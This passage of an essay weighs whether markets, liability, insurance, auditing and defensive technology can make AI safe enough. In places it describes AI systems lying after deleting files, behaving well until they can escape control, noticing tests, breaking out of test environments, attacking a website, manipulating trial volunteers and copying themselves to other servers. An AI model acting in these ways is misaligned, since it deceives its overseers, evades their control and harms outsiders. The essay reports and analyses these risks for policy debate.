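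Verdon also claims that the market is cautious by nature, because people and companies won't put money into things that have "negative utility to them". Fridman objected that markets involve manipulation and bad faith, and that buyers often lack information. Verdon replied that this is why we need free speech. Free speech does help buyers discover bad products, at least when someone who knows about the defect is willing to talk.

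Market pressure does less to prevent externalities, because those harms fall on people outside the transaction. Liability can close this gap by making the company pay for them. That is presumably why Verdon says companies *should* be liable, but his market then depends on courts and on the company surviving the accident with enough money to pay.

### What no regulator knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against central planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that much of what an economy needs to know is local and short-lived, such as which machine is standing idle or which supplier is late, and nobody can collect it all in one office. Prices make collecting it unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people all over the world use less tin without having to know why.

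Users have plenty of this local knowledge about AI. A lawyer may learn that a model invents court cases, and a farmer may learn that it confuses two crop diseases. A regulator who tried to list every such fault in advance would miss most of them, but each user only has to notice the faults that matter in their own work and stop paying for the product.

Beff goes further than Hayek. He thinks even a government that watched everything would fail, because regulators' models are too crude. On Manifold, he added that badly run companies die out, unlike most badly run governments, so companies get better at adapting while governments have less reason to.

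In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek wrote that factory smoke and some effects of deforestation harm people other than the owner, and that in such cases society needs a substitute for the price mechanism. His argument for markets also assumes that useful knowledge is spread among many people. But before a company releases a new model, nearly all knowledge of the model's dangers is held within that company. Buyers have had no chance to learn about them, and regulators know only what the company tells them.

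Beff also appeals to a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, the average growth rate of a population rises at a speed equal to the variance in growth rates among its members. Suppose two AI products each have half the market, and one is growing by 10% a year and the other by 30%. The average is 20% and the variance is 0.1², or 0.01, so the average begins to rise at one percentage point a year as the faster product gains market share. If both products were growing by 20%, the average would stay at 20%. Beff concludes that a society that suppresses variety stops adapting.

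Fitness in this theorem means only growth. The change in safety follows from the Price equation, a related result that Hendrycks uses. In a market like this one, average safety changes at a rate equal to the covariance between safety and growth, which is positive if safer products grow faster and negative if they grow more slowly. If the slower-growing product has a safety score of 90 and the faster-growing one has a score of 60, average safety initially falls at a rate of 1.5 points a year. If the scores are swapped, it initially rises at the same rate. More variety makes either change happen faster, so the theorem is a reason to expect safer AI only if we already know that customers prefer it.

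Hsu told Verdon on *Manifold* that worried people would welcome as much variety as possible if the chance of disaster stayed very low. Verdon replied that this trade isn't possible, because disruptive innovation comes from the same rare, unpredictable events they would be suppressing. He compared caution to keeping money out of the stock market, which keeps it safe but gives up the compound growth that investors get by taking calculated risks.

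A positive average return compounds only for investors who are never wiped out. If a bet multiplies your money by 1.5 with 95% probability and otherwise takes all of it, each round leaves you 42.5% richer on average, but if you stake everything twenty times in a row, you have only a 36% chance of having any money left. Investors avoid this by putting a little into each of many companies, and a venture capitalist can do very well even if most of them fail. Humanity can't do the same with a technology that might kill everyone, at least until some of us live beyond Earth, which may be one reason Verdon is so keen on Mars.

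Verdon told *Manifold* in 2026 that he used to want no central control at all but now thinks some balance is important. He reasons that since little information reaches the top of a hierarchy, few instructions should come back down. His model is the Federal Reserve, which sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He said that "maybe we can have some regulation" of AI on these lines, but that no current proposal has the right scope and that it is best to have none until people understand the technology. Waiting makes sense if the mistakes in the meantime are small. His principle also seems to favour a simple rule, that developers pay for the harm they cause, over a long manual of approved methods.

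### Bootleggers and start-ups

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain why American states banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on principle, and bootleggers welcomed them because they removed legal competition. Andreessen borrowed the phrase when he compared AI regulation to Prohibition in his essay. He repeated the comparison a month later on a podcast that his firm sponsors, as Fortune (2023) reported.

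Suppose a government requires every AI developer to hold a licence, and the tests and paperwork cost $10 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue. Verdon's company, Extropic, raised $14.1 million in its first funding round, so a start-up of that size would have to spend 71% of its money before building anything. Many start-ups would give up. The large company might lobby for the licence and sincerely describe it as a safety measure.

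This is a safety argument as well as a complaint about fairness, because the other mechanisms all depend on competition. Customers can't reject a bad AI if there is nothing else to buy, and fewer developers would run fewer experiments. Andreessen therefore wants big AI companies to build as fast and aggressively as they can, but without a "government-protect[ed] cartel" that shields them from rivals.

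A rule can work even if a company profits from it. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but Americans also drank less, at least in the early years. Yandle's story helps explain which rules governments pass, but we still have to look at a rule's effects to find out whether it reduces danger. A licence that applied only to the largest developers would also reverse the result of the calculation above, since start-ups would pay nothing.

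Andreessen's firm, a16z, has its own interest in the debate because it owns shares in many start-ups. In a later essay, it applies the same comparison to advocacy groups and explains that it built its political operation to defend start-ups against them. Anyone who distrusts OpenAI's support for regulation because OpenAI might gain from it should distrust a16z's opposition for the same reason, or judge both on their arguments.

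### Which harms customers can punish

Markets improve safety best when buyers can see the fault, it happens often enough for people to learn from it, everyone survives it, and the harm falls on the buyer or the seller. AI can cause harms that meet all, some or almost none of these conditions.

| Harm | Can the buyer see it? | Can people learn from repeated cases? | Who suffers? |
|---|---|---|---|
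| A coding assistant breaks a customer's program | Yes, usually within days | Yes | The buyer |
| A chatbot flatters a user into a bad decision | Often not | Yes, but slowly | The user, sometimes the family |
| A bank's AI wrongly turns down loan applicants | Only if somebody compares many cases | Yes | Mostly the applicants |
| A model helps a terrorist design a pathogen | Yes, and the buyer is pleased | Perhaps, at a terrible price | Everyone else |
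| An AI behaves well until it can escape control | No | From minor cases, but not from the worst one | Everyone |

Most everyday AI failures belong near the top of the table, which may be why accelerationists who build and sell software find the market argument so convincing. The loan example is harder for markets to handle, because the bank loses only a little business when it turns away good customers, while the applicants lose more and did not choose the AI.

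In the pathogen case, the market rewards the company that helped the terrorist, because he got what he asked for and would buy from it again. A developer might still refuse such requests to protect its reputation or avoid a lawsuit, but its other customers may resent the refusals if they also block harmless questions about biology. Andreessen does not rely on the market alone to solve this problem. He wants governments to help build the defences he recommends against misuse, which is a safety initiative in the ordinary sense, though it does not restrict developers.

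Customers might learn about loss of control from minor cases. If an AI agent deletes a company's files and then lies about it, the company will complain, and rival developers will advertise agents that don't. The industry could learn a great deal this way before anyone builds a system that can do more harm. But a developer can satisfy the customer either by making the agent honest or by training it until nobody catches it lying, and Hendrycks worries that the customer can't tell the two apart.

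## The case that the danger is real and that markets underprice it

A developer that trains an AI until nobody catches it lying may believe it has fixed the problem. People who fear loss of control think a catastrophe could begin this way, with a company releasing an AI that seems to work extremely well. They don't expect a company to knowingly release one that is about to turn on it.

### How people could lose control

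The argument has four premises:

1. People will probably build AI systems that surpass them at planning, science, persuasion and other work that brings power.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intend.
3. A system can pursue almost any goal more successfully if it keeps running and controls more resources.
4. If a capable system gains power while pursuing the wrong goal, people may be unable to take that power back.

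In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sees no reason to think that human brains, which have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, are the best minds anyone could build. He also expects people to use better minds even if they distrust them. He imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and work in a laboratory in return for food and entertainment. When a pandemic starts, people face enormous pressure to let the chimps design a vaccine. Politicians and generals want their advice too, and those who refuse it lose to rivals who accept it. The chimps, which have never cared about people, gain influence all over the world.

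Developers can't write a goal directly into a neural network, so they rely on rewards like the ones that taught ChatGPT to flatter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Even an accurate reward can teach the wrong goal. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same rewards in training, so the researchers could not tell which goal the agent had learned until they moved the coin.

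*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that the argument about survival and resources resembles a theory of international relations. A government with more power can usually get more of whatever it wants. But a system that only has to finish a spreadsheet this afternoon would gain little from controlling a power station. Agents also don't always take what would be useful to them, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. The premise is most plausible for systems that pursue broad goals over months, which companies have good commercial reasons to build.

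People usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. Carlsmith thinks this might not work for AI because, unlike a crashed plane, a dangerous AI could hide from investigators and copy itself. He compares it to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. A building that stored such a virus would need to be far safer than any bridge or airliner from the first day.

The weakest premise is that people could not take the power back. Developers would have to miss the problem, and then other companies, governments and perhaps other AIs would all have to fail to contain it. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that harmful power-seeking would grow until it disempowered all of humanity, assuming the earlier steps in his argument had happened. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models had shown early forms of the necessary abilities in laboratories, but typically failed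 in basic ways or got caught. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that agents from leading labs have repeatedly broken out of test environments since July, though none of these incidents ended in a lasting loss of control.

It is only partly reassuring that people catch some failures, because a system that predicts consequences better should make fewer mistakes that reveal what it is doing. Rose Hadshar examined the evidence for several of these premises in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). Rendall and colleagues quote her conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

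### Catastrophe by request

An AI could also help cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what its user asks. This would require someone who wants mass death to get enough help from an AI to build a weapon, the world's defences to fail, and the attack to kill everyone or make recovery impossible.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) worry most that a single motivated person with a capable AI might do what used to take a team of experts. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

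Getting from mass death to extinction is much harder. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population and the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, but humanity recovered from both. An engineered pathogen might be worse than any natural one, but it would still have to reach people on remote islands and in isolated villages. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why these survivors could not adapt and rebuild. Misuse might therefore be the most likely way for AI to kill a hundred million people, but not the most likely way for it to end humanity.

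### Losing influence slowly

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans could lose power without a rogue AI or a terrorist. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because you earned wages to pay them with. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies have to satisfy people both as workers and as customers.

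Suppose AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. Wages shrink, so people have less to spend, and companies increasingly serve automated businesses. Governments need their citizens less, because they can tax the profits from AI instead of people's earnings. Governments could share out that revenue, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder version, people stay rich but gradually lose their say over what the economy is for. In the harsher version, automated businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

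If this happened, it would also undermine Verdon's argument that customers will select for friendly AI. Customers influence what companies make because they have money to spend. If automated businesses did most of the spending, the market would select for AI that suited those businesses, even if every AI obeyed its owner.

The least convincing premise is that people would let this continue until it was too late. For years they would still have votes and own property, including shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI would fall behind countries that didn't, and that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics. This explains well why one company or country might fail to stop, but it is less clear why voters everywhere would let this continue once they saw their incomes falling.

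### How far the worried disagree

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the most extreme position. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, almost literally for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. They think developers would have to get its goals right on the first serious attempt, and that nobody knows how to do this.

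Hinton and Bengio accept much of the same argument but are far less certain of the conclusion. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Bengio has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, which suggests he thinks safe advanced AI is possible. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic than either in one way, because they think humanity could lose control even if researchers aligned each individual system.

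Some people building AI are worried too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The 25% covers severe misuse and the destabilisation of society, so it is not an estimate of extinction.

### What a safety measure is worth, and to whom

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can spend $10 billion on a safety measure that lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The company's owners would lose the full $1 trillion if everyone died, so the measure is worth 1% of that to them, or $10 billion, and at best they break even.

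If we value the lives of the world's 8 billion or so people at $1 million each, less than a tenth of what American regulators typically use, extinction would cost $8,000 trillion. The measure is worth 1% of that to humanity, or $80 trillion, which is 8,000 times what it is worth to the owners. This estimate leaves out everyone who might have been born later.

The conclusion depends on how well the measure works. If it lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would be worth $8 billion to humanity, and nobody should buy it for $10 billion. But for any reduction between about one in 800,000 and one in 100, humanity should want the measure and the owners, if they care only about money, should refuse it. This can happen without any market error, because the owners have correctly calculated what they stand to lose.

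CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, could be worth more than $1 trillion. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But even investors who fully believe the warning have a financial reason to price in only their own losses.

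### Why the usual pressures are too weak

Liability narrows this gap only if companies expect to pay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies that choose how many AI agents to use and how much to spend on checking them. As the cost they expect to bear for failures falls towards zero, their spending on checks also falls towards zero, until they do only the minimum. Fines, insurance requirements and reputational damage raise that spending again.

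But a company can't lose more than it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a court could take only the $50 billion, so the company expects to pay $500 million. It would turn down a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that for large companies the problem matters only in large catastrophes, and cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that the effect is real. After human extinction there would be no courts, so the company would pay nothing.

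Most knowledge of a model's dangers stays inside the company that built it, so customers can't tell which of two equally good-looking products is safer, and the company that spent more on safety can't charge more for it. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know how safe its product is. Anthropic acknowledges in its draft prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times, that models may notice when they are being tested, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

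A company that discovers how to make AI safer may also be unable to keep most of the benefit. Suppose a new technique costs $300 million to develop and is worth $100 million to each of five developers. All five would gain by sharing the cost, but none will develop it alone if the others can copy it for free. Secrecy doesn't solve this, because a rival that never learns the technique remains dangerous to everyone. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that other companies may not take similar precautions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

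An accident at one company can hurt its competitors too. According to the same filing, a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation (Mint, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). This gives companies a reason to share safety techniques with rivals, but it also makes being careful less profitable, because a careful company may still suffer for another's carelessness.

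Finally, market discipline usually comes after the accident. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Those losses gave every aircraft maker a powerful reason to be careful. But this discipline worked because airlines, passengers and investors were still there to punish Boeing. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe.

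*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites economist Charles Jones's estimate that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, even if the danger is as low as LeCun thinks. That figure assumes the risk would be removed completely, which nobody can guarantee. The paper contrasts the 10% with an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and calls the underinvestment "colossal". Safety could well be worth 10% of consumption, but the comparison does not show how much another billion dollars of research would reduce the risk.

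### "The owners would die too"

An accelerationist can reply that the calculation leaves out the owners' lives. A factory owner can avoid his own smoke by living upwind, but the people who run AI companies couldn't escape human extinction. They have children and want to grow old, so on this view they have reason enough to prevent it without a regulator.

This is a good reply. Suppose 10,000 owners and executives each value their own lives at $100 million. That adds $1 trillion to what they would lose, so the measure is now worth $20 billion to them, and they would buy it for $10 billion. But they would still refuse to pay $30 billion for it, although it would be worth $80 trillion to humanity. Selling shares to millions of savers would not help much either, because somebody with a few shares in a pension fund has no say over the safety budget.

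Self-preservation restrains a developer even less when several companies are taking the same risk. If ten developers each add one percentage point to the danger, a developer that stops gives up all its profits, but its owners still face the other nine points.

Owners also have to believe in the danger before it can restrain them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls the assumption that companies and governments take existential risk into account "more tenuous" than the claim that the risk is serious. Carlsmith compares the problem to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. If ten companies honestly estimate the risk of releasing a system, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release it, and that estimate may be the most mistaken.

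Some people recognize the danger and build AI anyway. Carlsmith points out that people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, their country and scientific discovery. An executive who expects AI to cure a disease that would otherwise kill him might reasonably accept a small chance of dying sooner, but he would be accepting it for 8 billion other people too. Others, including Anthropic's founders, say they are building AI partly to help the world avoid its dangers. They may be right, but then safety depends on their judgement as well as their fear of death.

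So the reply shows that owners would not knowingly release a system that was almost certain to kill them. It gives much less reason to think they would hold back a system with a 1% risk of killing them, when half the industry does not believe in that risk.

### What the International AI Safety Report found

Bengio and colleagues list market failure as one of four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and much of the harm from AI falls on third parties. In their example, somebody uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, and the victim's suffering is not part of the cost of developing the product.

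They also report that a company may lose customers to less cautious rivals if it delays a release for more testing, and that governments may face the same problem if they think other countries are being less careful. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these work in the long run. Victims can sue AI companies under existing law, but it is unclear how well this will work, because it can be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because the developer, the company that built the application and the user may all share responsibility.

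More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including sceptics such as Kapoor, who was one of its writers. Representatives of over 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The report says that market dynamics "may" give companies the wrong incentives, but it does not estimate how much safety is missing or what share of the shortfall concerns extinction.

The paper also doesn't claim that governments would do better. It makes no policy recommendations and warns that rules based on weak evidence could be ineffective or harmful. Another of the four obstacles it describes is that institutions are slow, since major laws usually take years to pass while the best models improve from month to month. If markets provide too little safety, a safety initiative could improve on them or make things worse, depending on how well it is designed.

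## Positions in between: liability, insurance and defensive technology

Some people think AI companies have too little reason to be safe, but they don't want officials telling engineers how to build AI. They would change what companies pay for, what buyers know or which technologies get funding, and leave the rest to competition.

### Charging for near misses

Under American law, someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), compares this to a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he should have been driving such a large vehicle. Similarly, it would probably ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. A developer that took every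 customary precaution could therefore owe no damages, even if it suspected that none of the precautions would work.

Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under strict liability, a developer that knew the industry's best practices were inadequate would have a reason to find better ones or to wait. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill that would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence.

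Strict liability still fails when the damage is greater than the company can pay, so Weil wants courts to charge for some of the risk in advance. He imagines an AI that runs a drug trial, struggles to find volunteers, and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The AI has deceived people in a way that neither its developer nor the drug company wanted, and a more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. Weil would have the court award punitive damages for that larger risk, on top of compensation for the patients.

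Suppose that releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but no company could pay $10 trillion after a catastrophe. If the release also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss, a court could charge $10 billion for one, which would make the company's expected payment equal to the expected harm. This works because a near miss is 1,000 times as likely as the catastrophe. If it were only 10 times as likely, the court would have to charge $1 trillion, which would bankrupt almost any developer. Extinction was earlier assigned a cost of $8,000 trillion. At that figure, even a company that could pay $1 trillion per near miss would face the full expected cost only if near misses were at least 8,000 times as likely as extinction.

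The proposal therefore makes companies pay for externalities when a danger gives plenty of warning, but does little about an AI that behaves well until it can escape. Weil concedes this in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his longer law article. He also concedes that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making the large one less likely, so he would allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. Judges and juries would need to understand AI safety very well to apply that test.

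Courts could adopt strict liability for AI on their own, but the punitive damages Weil proposes would need new law. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and he knows of no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make that change.

Even a company that expects to pay for all its own accidents has little reason to fund research that makes its rivals safer. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies for that research. The company also wouldn't pay for the harm if one of its releases panicked rivals into rushing out dangerous products.

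Accelerationists should find the first half of the proposal, strict liability, hard to reject, since Verdon himself says that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does. Weil argues that strict liability also avoids the dispute over how dangerous AI is, because a company whose product turns out to be safe will pay very little. But punitive damages reopen that dispute, since a court has to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and Verdon thinks nobody can do that. Weil also admits that developers might move to countries with weaker rules.

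Some people who want more regulation think Weil expects too much of the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly targets the main problem.

Lawmakers have not adopted his plan. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish their safety plans, caps penalties at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*). That is close to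 the opposite of strict liability, because a developer that was careless but not reckless could avoid paying damages.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. A developer that underestimated the risk would then have to persuade an insurer, which has its own money at stake, to accept that estimate.

But insurance can make people less careful, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers limit it by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, making them pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from compulsory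 cover, though he says it did not fund his research.

He first asks whether companies are careless enough for insurers to improve on their existing precautions. He sees little room for improvement when a product hurts the people who buy it, because customers and courts already punish that. He sees much more room when a rare, large accident hurts outsiders. His example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

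A start-up with $100 million in assets might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up is judgment-proof beyond its assets, so it expects to pay only $100,000 a year. If the law required it to insure against the full harm, a fair premium would be $10 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would cut that premium by $5 million, provided the insurer could tell that the precaution worked.

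Whether insurers would do this work depends on the kind of risk, the customer, the insurer and the competition between insurers. Critics of insurance as a form of regulation have found that some insurers charged too little in order to win customers, and that others encouraged customers to comply only superficially or hide information. If one insurer pays for safety research, its rivals may also benefit without contributing. American car insurers overcame this problem by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. They could do so partly because a few large insurers held most of the market and none of them cared which carmaker sold the most cars.

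Trout therefore wants a narrow law that makes a few major developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He would like a single specialised insurer to cover all of these developers, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its customers. He would not let a developer satisfy the law with a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else, because the developer would still bear its own risk.

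Insurance would benefit the richest companies mostly through shared research and a second opinion to counter founders' overconfidence. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion for one company, which Alphabet or Microsoft could already pay themselves. In 2025 he thought a $20 billion bill might bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI. That is less likely now that Anthropic may be worth more than $1 trillion, but an accident that caused $1 trillion in damage would still far exceed what insurers could cover.

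Nobody can sell insurance against extinction. Trout hopes that preventing smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely, which is true only if the two have similar causes. He has suggested elsewhere that the government could charge developers a premium for disasters too large to insure and spend the money on safety. This would in effect be a tax on risk, and somebody would have to decide how large the risk was.

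At the end of 2025, few insurance policies mentioned AI. Brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most familiar AI failures, such as invented facts and copyright violations, because the policies' general wording didn't exclude them. But as losses grew, more insurers were adding AI exclusions, while a few were starting to offer AI-specific cover. Catastrophes were largely uninsured. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they also limit the payment for each claim.

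An accelerationist could object that an insurer able to stop a company from operating is in effect a licensing agency. A mutual insurer owned by the largest developers might also charge newcomers so much that they gave up, which is the "bootlegger" problem again. Safety advocates can object that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Weil and Arnold add in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If a company owes its victims nothing, its insurer owes them nothing either and has no reason to inspect the company.

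### What nuclear liability did to incentives

The United States has tried a version of this with nuclear power. In the 1950s, companies were afraid that one accident could ruin them, and private insurers would cover only part of the damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability and promised government money for damage beyond what private insurance covered. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with an industry pool. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion.

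The cap removes operators' legal reason to prevent harm beyond $16 billion, even though the Fukushima accident cost Japan well over $100 billion. Sharing the bill also weakens each operator's incentive to prevent accidents. If an accident cost $9.5 billion more than private insurance covered and the owners of 95 reactors split the excess equally, the owner of the reactor that failed would pay only $100 million of it. Trout adds that the government charged essentially flat rates for its guarantee, so operators did not pay less for being safer.

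But the pool also gave every operator a reason to worry about the others. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. Fear of tougher regulation and public anger probably mattered at least as much as the pool. Even with a liability cap, operators also had a strong reason to be careful, since a meltdown destroys a very expensive reactor.

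American nuclear power has been much safer than coal, but a federal regulator has supervised it closely throughout, so we can't tell from its record how much the insurance contributed. Weil thinks the whole arrangement, including the regulation, almost entirely stifled the industry. Accelerationists often cite nuclear power as an example of the harm caution can do.

Weil opposes a similar cap for AI. He argues that a cap makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. Engineers also know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for an AI much more capable than today's.

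### Private auditors in California

A careful developer can't charge more for safety if buyers can't recognise it. On 9 September 2026, California passed two laws meant to make safety easier to recognise.

SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these auditors must manage conflicts of interest and not be controlled by the companies they assess. Those companies may pay them market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

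CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes successive drafts of the bill, and an early one gave developers a strong incentive to take part. If an approved private body had certified a developer's model, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Developers now have less reason to seek an audit, but they also get less legal protection from hiring a lenient auditor.

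From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California's AI laws to join a state register first. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after the audit before taking such a job. Auditors must also report what they could not examine, and the state can remove them from the register for misconduct. But auditors give their reports to the company that hired them, and neither law requires anyone to publish the results.

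These laws could reduce the information problem if buyers come to trust the auditors. They do much less about externalities, because a customer who learns that a model endangers strangers still has little reason to pay more for a safer one.

A developer can also hire a more lenient auditor next time, even if no single payment depends on the result. Auditors may depend on the developer's resources too. In the summer of 2026, the non-profit METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits given by OpenAI, and a model from the same family as the attackers (*California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office). An investigator that can't work without the company's help is easier to pressure, though this doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong.

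According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. A register could make a bad auditor look respectable. The policy analyst Justine Gluck told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards requiring audits. That may worry accelerationists, but safety advocates who think voluntary audits are too weak will hope she is right.

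### Speeding up defence

Buterin argued for defensive acceleration (d/acc) in a November 2023 essay. He wants governments, donors and engineers to put more effort into inventions that mainly help defenders. These include protection against disease, hacking and misinformation, and equipment that helps people survive if large systems fail.

Suppose each person who catches an engineered virus infects three others. If better ventilation and air filters prevent 70% of those infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. Nobody has to identify the terrorist or read his messages. The proposal is "decentralised" in that Buterin prefers defences that work without putting anyone in charge, unlike the global surveillance that bayeslord feared from Bostrom.

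Markets provide too few of these defences because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay. A restaurant that cleans its air also protects everyone its customers meet later that week. Subsidies, donations or public purchases can make up the difference without restricting AI developers. But somebody has to decide what counts as defensive, and that can be hard. Software that finds security holes, for example, helps thieves as well as the owners trying to fix them.

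Buterin and Verdon debated on a podcast in April 2026. The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describe d/acc as accelerating more carefully than e/acc, to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Both men fear concentrated power and like open-source technology, which helps explain why Buterin doesn't simply join the campaign to confine AI to a few trusted labs. They disagree about whether people can or should steer AI's progress, a question that a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists first in its summary of the debate.

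Verdon's usual argument against steering is that those who slow down lose to those who don't. This is much less persuasive against d/acc, because a country can build better vaccines or more secure software without slowing down. Governments have steered technology this way before, by subsidising solar panels long before the panels could compete with coal. Manufacturers learned to make them cheaply, and people now buy them regardless of why the price fell. Holding back a technology that rivals want is harder, but most of Buterin's proposal doesn't require that.

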